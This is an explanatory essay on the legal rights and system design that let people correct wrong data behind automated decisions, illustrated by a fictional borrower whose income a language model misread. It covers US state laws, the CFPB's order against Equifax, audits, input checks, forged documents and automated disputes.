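Colorado's AI Act of 2024 contained one of the clearest American rights to correct the data behind an automated decision. After an unfavorable decision about a job, a loan or another important matter, the law would have given the person the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. It never came into force in that form. The legislature delayed it to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court stopped its enforcement in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*.

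In May 2026 Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the basic sequence of notice, correction and human review. The right of correction applies to factually wrong personal data, which would include Ana's misread dates and the other woman's job. It is much less likely to cover "introvert", and it does not cover an unfair prediction based on true facts.

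California's general right to correct personal information has covered job applicants since 2023. The state's privacy act counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of someone, so Ana could ask a large employer to correct one. The regulations let the employer consider all the circumstances, including whether the information is objective or subjective, so it could accept her evidence about the dates and still reject her view of her own personality.

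Further Californian rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that already use such technology. An employer must give notice before using it and, on request, explain how it reached the result. People can also opt out in some cases, but an employer need not offer this if it lets them appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so they don't apply if someone who understands the score reviews it with other information and has the authority to depart from it. Evidence from child-welfare screening suggests that such a reviewer can still miss a wrong input.

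The Eightfold case could change which of these rights apply. California's privacy act largely exempts data that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. If hiring scores count as consumer reports, applicants would gain the federal rights to get a copy of their file and dispute its contents, but could lose the state's broader right to correct inferences in it.

In August 2026, California's legislature also passed SB 947, a bill about firing and discipline. According to Mills, it would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions and require them to verify the result independently, for example against the employee's work. Workers would learn what data the system had used and how to reach a human reviewer. The bill needed the governor's signature by 30 September and would take effect in July 2027. It would not have helped Ana with her application, because it does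 not cover hiring.

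## Designing an AI system whose inputs can be corrected

Ana Morales still needs a car, so she applies to another lender, which uses a language model to read payslips. Her employer pays her $1,850 before tax every two weeks, or about $4,008 a month. Her payslip doesn't state the length of the pay period, and the model records $1,850 as her monthly income. The lender refuses any loan whose payments would exceed 15% of income. Her payments would be $480 a month, which is 12% of her true income but 26% of the recorded figure, so the software rejects her application.

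In a *correctable system*, people can find a wrong input, check it, change it everywhere the system used it, and have the decision made again. All four are necessary, so a lender that corrects an applicant's income on file but doesn't reconsider its refusal to lend does not have a correctable system.

### Explanations, appeals and recourse

The lender could tell Ana that her payments would be too high for her income. That would accurately explain how the software reached its answer, but it would not show that the income figure is wrong.

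Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) find a similar weakness in more technical explanations. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, they prove that, for three common methods, even an explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases. For example, an explanation might show that asking for a larger loan would raise Ana's chances. That would suggest a fault in the model, but the model could still be right about Ana. Most models are wrong about someone, so such a fault is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

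A wrong input is a strong reason to contest a decision. Suppose a lender approves a loan when *p*(*x*), the estimated chance of repayment given the inputs *x*, is above a threshold *τ*. If the lender holds false inputs *x̃*, and *p*(*x̃*) is below *τ* while *p*(*x*) is above it, the refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard. To defend it, the lender would have to argue that its own model is unreliable. But the applicant has to show both that the input is false and that correcting it would change the result. An applicant can prove her income with documents, but only someone with access to the model can show whether the correction would change the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose letting people see the inputs used about them and test a limited number of alternatives.

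If Ana appeals and the reviewer sees only her recorded income of $1,850 a month, the reviewer will uphold the refusal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for more than a second look at the decision, including guaranteed access to the record for reviewers and a clear path from their decisions to remedies and policy changes. An appeal system that met these conditions would have much of what a correctable system needs, but it would do nothing for people who don't appeal.

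*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on changing one's situation to get a better result next time. The lender might tell Ana to earn at least $3,200 a month, or borrow less so that her payments stay below about $277. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that such advice assumes the original decision was sound. If Ana follows it, she may buy a cheaper car because a machine misread her payslip.

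The advice about income could expose the error, since Ana already earns more than $3,200. But several changes would each reverse the refusal, and the lender chooses which to mention. If it mentions only the smaller loan, Ana learns nothing about her recorded income. Huang and Grote consider advice of this kind an inefficient way to find errors in data. It is simpler to show her the recorded income of $1,850 a month.

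### The parts of a correctable system

Each part of this design answers a failure in an existing system.

1. The lender saves every input, along with the version of the model, at the moment of decision. Researchers had to recalculate Allegheny County's risk scores later, when some families' records had already changed.
2. The saved copy gives the origin of each input, including the document and line it came from and whether a person or a model read it. A collector that buys a debt as a line in a spreadsheet has no such trail to follow.
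3. The applicant sees the inputs before the decision, or at the latest with it. Few refused borrowers ask for their credit report, so a right to request the record is not enough.
4. The applicant can dispute an input in her own words and attach documents, and all of this reaches the investigator. The credit bureaus reduced letters to numeric codes and generally kept the documents to themselves.
5. The investigator consults a source that the original error could not have affected. A card issuer that rechecks its own faulty ledger will confirm the same false late payment.
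6. A written rule settles what happens when nobody can establish the truth. The duty to delete unverifiable items looks clear in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but courts have still made consumers prove that an entry was wrong.
7. The software makes the decision again after a correction. Ana's first lender had no duty to reconsider her application.
8. The lender notifies everyone who received the old value. Banks can go on using a false death record after the Social Security Administration has corrected its own copy.
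9. The system blocks the old value if it arrives again. Equifax's matching rules could let a deleted debt return under another collector's name.
10. Staff audit random cases, including approvals and refusals that nobody disputed. Michigan discovered how many of its fraud findings were false by reviewing uncontested cases too.
11. The lender calculates error rates by source, such as each design of payslip. Without them, it could correct Ana's income and misread her colleague's payslip the next day.

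The rule for unverifiable items has to suit the input. Deleting an unverifiable debt helps the applicant, but deleting Ana's income would leave the lender with no basis for approving her. For an input like income, the rule should specify a substitute, such as the average of her employer's payments into her bank account over three months.

The lender should make the new decision from the saved inputs, changing only the disputed value. If it gave the payslip to the language model again, the model might read another field differently, and nobody could tell which change had altered the result. Switching to a newer version of the model would cause the same problem.

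The system also needs a low standard of evidence for opening an investigation and a higher one for reversing a decision, a distinction that Huang and Grote draw. Ana's payslip should be enough to start a check, even if the lender wants her employer's confirmation before changing anything. Equifax's strict document rules didn't make this distinction, so a letter that was insufficient as proof couldn't start an investigation either.

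### What the CFPB ordered Equifax to build

The CFPB's 2025 order against Equifax, which included a $15 million penalty, can serve as a specification for several of these parts. It requires an online portal that shows the disputed item as it appears in the file and helps the person identify the exact field that is wrong. The portal must offer every dispute code that Equifax uses, with an example of each. The descriptions must match the ones that furnishers receive, so people know what furnishers will see.

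For each type of dispute, the portal must also give examples of useful information and of documents that Equifax accepts as proof. Before submitting a dispute, people have to check that their documents are complete and legible. They can then track the dispute and download two years of past disputes. Equifax may not require people to accept arbitration to use the portal.

An AI system could improve on the codes. A language model can read Ana's description and assign it a category for the lender's statistics, while the investigator works from her full text. If the category were badly chosen, the statistics would be less accurate, but the investigator would still have her evidence.

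Equifax's investigations must meet other requirements besides the logic rules for furnishers' replies and the statistics on each furnisher. If someone disputes the same item again and the dispute is not frivolous, Equifax may not decide against them until it has reviewed the earlier disputes to find out why the problem keeps coming up. In bankruptcy disputes, it must check the court's records or another public source. Every two years, it must also audit any vendor that helps verify bankruptcies.

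The letters that report results must show the disputed account before and after the investigation. They must also distinguish changes caused by the dispute from other changes. That distinction was missing from the industry's 2011 figures.

Unusually, the order also requires evidence that people understand the system. An outside consultant had to test the portal and letters with consumers within a year, and Equifax must repeat such tests at least every two years. A lender could run a similar test by showing 50 people a page of inputs with one planted error and counting how many notice it.

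The order has a large gap, however, because the quarterly and monthly reviews it requires sample only disputes, and the statistics on furnishers also come from disputes. Equifax could meet every requirement and still not know how many errors are in the files of people who have never complained. The order also binds only Equifax, so it creates no duty for lenders to reconsider anyone.

It is too early to judge the results, because the order gave Equifax until mid-May 2026 to open the new portal and there seems to be no published measurement of its effect on corrections. The CFPB's docket lists no change to the order, but such orders can end early. The agency ended a separate five-year order from 2023, against TransUnion, nearly three years early, according to American Banker's *CFPB makes early exit from consent order against TransUnion*.

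### A year of decisions at the payslip lender

Suppose Ana's new lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and 3% of them, or 3,000, involve a material input error. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a model misreads a payslip. It reports tests of AI on 120 real customer documents at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The best set-up used text recognition and search to find the relevant pages, then gave only those pages to a small model that can read images. It got 87% of all fields right, compared with 55% when the same model received whole documents.

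Payslips were easier because they are short. The best set-up read 189 of 195 payslip fields correctly, an error rate of 3.1% per field, with a range of about 1% to 7% from sampling error alone. If a decision used five fields, each with an independent 3% chance of error, it would have a 14% chance of involving at least one misreading, though many misreadings would be too small to matter. Larger models may do better than the small ones in the study. At OCBC, analysts check every field before anyone relies on it, and their corrections help improve the model's instructions.

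The table compares four ways for the lender to deal with its 3,000 errors. The results overlap, so they should not be added together.

| Measure | Assumption | Errors fixed or prevented in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes after a decision | 7.2% of errors corrected, as in the earlier illustration | 216 |
| Correcting the cases in a random audit | 2,000 cases checked | About 60 |
| Showing every applicant the inputs | 60% recognise the error, half of those object, and the lender corrects 80% of those cases | 720 |
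| Repairing one payslip template | 40% of errors come from it | 1,200 |

The figures for disputes and for showing the inputs are probably too high, because some misreadings make an applicant's income look larger, and applicants may not report those. Ana, for example, might not have complained if the model had read her pay as $18,500. The audit also covers these cases.

An audit of random cases corrects few errors, but it lets the lender estimate the error rate, which disputes alone could not do. If the audit finds 60 errors in 2,000 cases, the estimate is 3%, give or take about 0.75 percentage points.

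The audit can also reveal a common cause. Suppose 24 of the 60 errors involve payslips from one payroll company, whose template leaves out the pay period. If 5% of all payslips use that template, only about three of the 60 errors should involve it by chance. The model treats every payslip with that template as monthly, which is right for some employees but wrong for Ana. Scaled up, 24 cases in 2,000 suggest 1,200 errors a year, although the true number could be between about 700 and 1,700.

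The lender can find this out in less than a year by auditing 500 cases each quarter. The first batch should contain about 15 errors, including six from the faulty template. Fixing the template at the end of March would prevent about 900 errors over the rest of the year. Because the lender has recorded the origin of each input, it can also search for the 300 or so decisions already based on the template's errors and run them again.

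Repairing the template on 1 January would still leave 1,800 other errors. At the same dispute rate, applicants would get about 130 of them corrected, so the lender would need to keep auditing. It might find that the remaining errors have no common cause.

### Checking inputs before the decision

Ana's payslip has enough information to reveal the mistake. It is dated 12 June and gives her total pay for the year so far as $22,200, which is 12 payments of $1,850. If $1,850 were her monthly pay, the total could be no more than $11,100 by then. Software could compare the payment with the year's total and ask for the pay period before making a decision.

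Some systems already apply rules of this kind. *LAVA* (2026), which audits Canadian financial documents, checks whether a payslip shows both current pay and the total for the year. It also marks a payslip as invalid if the current employment insurance contribution is blank or zero and contributions for the year exceed the legal maximum, which is C$1,049.12 in the published example.

A check that compares two figures works only if they come from different places. The payslip instructions in *ESCROW* (2026) tell the model to copy the basic pay from the printed line and never to calculate it from the hourly rate and hours. Otherwise the model could calculate a missing figure itself, and the comparison would automatically succeed.

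Someone also has to think of the right checks. According to *PrismaDV* (2026), engineers often write checks one column at a time, so large tables are usually only partly covered. The paper's tool generates checks by examining both the data and the program that will use the data. In Ana's case, the lender's program divides the loan payment by monthly income, which is a reason to check that the income figure is monthly. A general check that income is a positive number would have missed the error.

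*Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), a demonstration of the same tool, warns that overly strict tests produce false alarms until people start to ignore them. Suppose the check on yearly totals flags 80% of the 1,200 template errors, but also flags 2% of the 97,000 correct cases, perhaps because those applicants received a bonus. Staff would see 960 real errors and 1,940 false alarms. That may be tolerable if the software first asks the applicant how often her employer pays her, since most flags would then need no staff time.

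### Cost and delay

The audit would be inexpensive. If each of the 2,000 cases takes half an hour, the total is 1,000 hours, or half of one full-time job. At $40 an hour, that is $40,000 a year, or 40 cents per application. If the audit leads to the template being repaired, it costs about $33 for each error prevented. Investigating disputes and keeping records would add to this.

A lender also has a stronger financial incentive to investigate errors than a credit bureau does, because it loses business when it wrongly refuses a reliable borrower and loses money when it lends based on an inflated income. Even at Equifax, where the incentive was weaker, the CFPB found that cost-effective ways to improve investigations were readily available.

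AI can do some of the checking. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), researchers evaluated about 7,000 automated checks on 200 applications and judged that 76% needed no manual validation. That share includes results with obvious mistakes, such as a misplaced digit, so it is not an accuracy rate. Still, it suggests that staff could concentrate on the remaining quarter or so of the fields.

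Showing people their inputs need not cause much delay. The lender can display the recorded income in the application form and ask Ana to confirm it. Some people will click through without reading, so the form should show the figure in terms they are likely to recognise, such as "$1,850 a month, or $22,200 a year". The lender can approve successful applicants at once and give the others a day to object before it makes the refusal final. An employer's confirmation may take longer, but only people who dispute an input would have to wait for it.

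### Gaming and forged documents

Companies often defend secrecy by arguing that people will game a system once they can see how it works. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as strategic behaviour that gets people outcomes they don't deserve. Their definition excludes using information to avoid an unjustified refusal, so Ana is not gaming the system when she corrects her income.

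Cofone and Strandburg also argue that a company can disclose different information to different audiences. The lender could show Ana her own inputs, let a regulator examine the full model, and publish its error rates. An applicant who learns that the lender misreads 3% of cases can't use that figure to get a loan. They would use error rates to decide when a company has to disclose more, for example if errors fall much more heavily on one group.

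False evidence is a more serious risk. Someone could claim the model had misread a payslip and then upload an altered one. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, tested whether experienced reviewers notice this kind of forgery. They used AI to replace the name, address and identifying numbers in 47 genuine financial documents, producing 134 forged files for three invented applicants. Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing anything was false.

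Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) included a concern that pointed to a real alteration. All 14 involved numbers that disagreed, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Reviewers noticed the alteration in nine of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, five of the 78 that conflicted only with another file, and none of the 31 without a contradiction. When they thought a page looked edited, they pointed to features of the genuine original.

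The study is small, has no unaltered files for comparison, and comes from Scam.ai, a forgery-detection firm. It still gives the lender a reason not to rely on a document's appearance. Software can compare numbers across a whole application, and the employer or payroll company can confirm the income directly. Hiding inputs from honest applicants would not stop forgers, who can alter a payslip before they apply.

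If a lender lets people test as many alternative inputs as they like, a dishonest applicant could find the lowest income that wins approval and forge a payslip to match. Huang and Grote suggest limiting the number of attempts. For correcting errors, the lender could go further and run the model only with values it has verified.

### Privacy

Saving the inputs creates a store of sensitive information that thieves might steal. The lender can reduce the risk by keeping only the values it used and the relevant part of each document, and by deleting them once the time for disputes has passed. The CFPB's Equifax order requires the company to keep most dispute records for three years but recordings of phone calls for only one. If a lender deletes the inputs too early, it can no longer rerun the decision.

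The page of inputs could also reach the wrong person, so the lender has to confirm who is asking. It should not do this with questions based on the disputed record, because some volunteers for Consumer Reports could not get their credit reports after failing such questions. Calling Ana's employer to check her income would disclose that she is applying for a loan, so the lender should let her choose another source, such as her bank's record of the payments.

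### Disputes sent by software

Applicants may soon have AI agents that automatically dispute every refusal. A single lender could probably handle this better than a credit bureau can. If a lender refuses 30,000 of its 100,000 applicants in a year and all of them dispute the decision, spending ten minutes on each dispute would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. Equifax receives about 25 times as many disputes in a month.

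The lender can also prioritize disputes that could change its decision. To find them, its software can rerun each decision with the value the applicant claims is right. If Ana's claimed income would turn her refusal into an approval, her dispute goes to the front of the queue. The lender can correct a postcode later if the correction wouldn't change the decision.

The CFPB is trying to control automated complaints by verifying users. It checks phone numbers, now emphasises that third parties must disclose their involvement, and plans to validate postal addresses. People must also accept certain statements before complaining, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026) calls these statements onerous and legally dubious. The lender needs fewer barriers because it already knows who applied. It can accept disputes through the applicant's account, whether she or her software wrote the text, and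 require each dispute to concern an input it used in her case.
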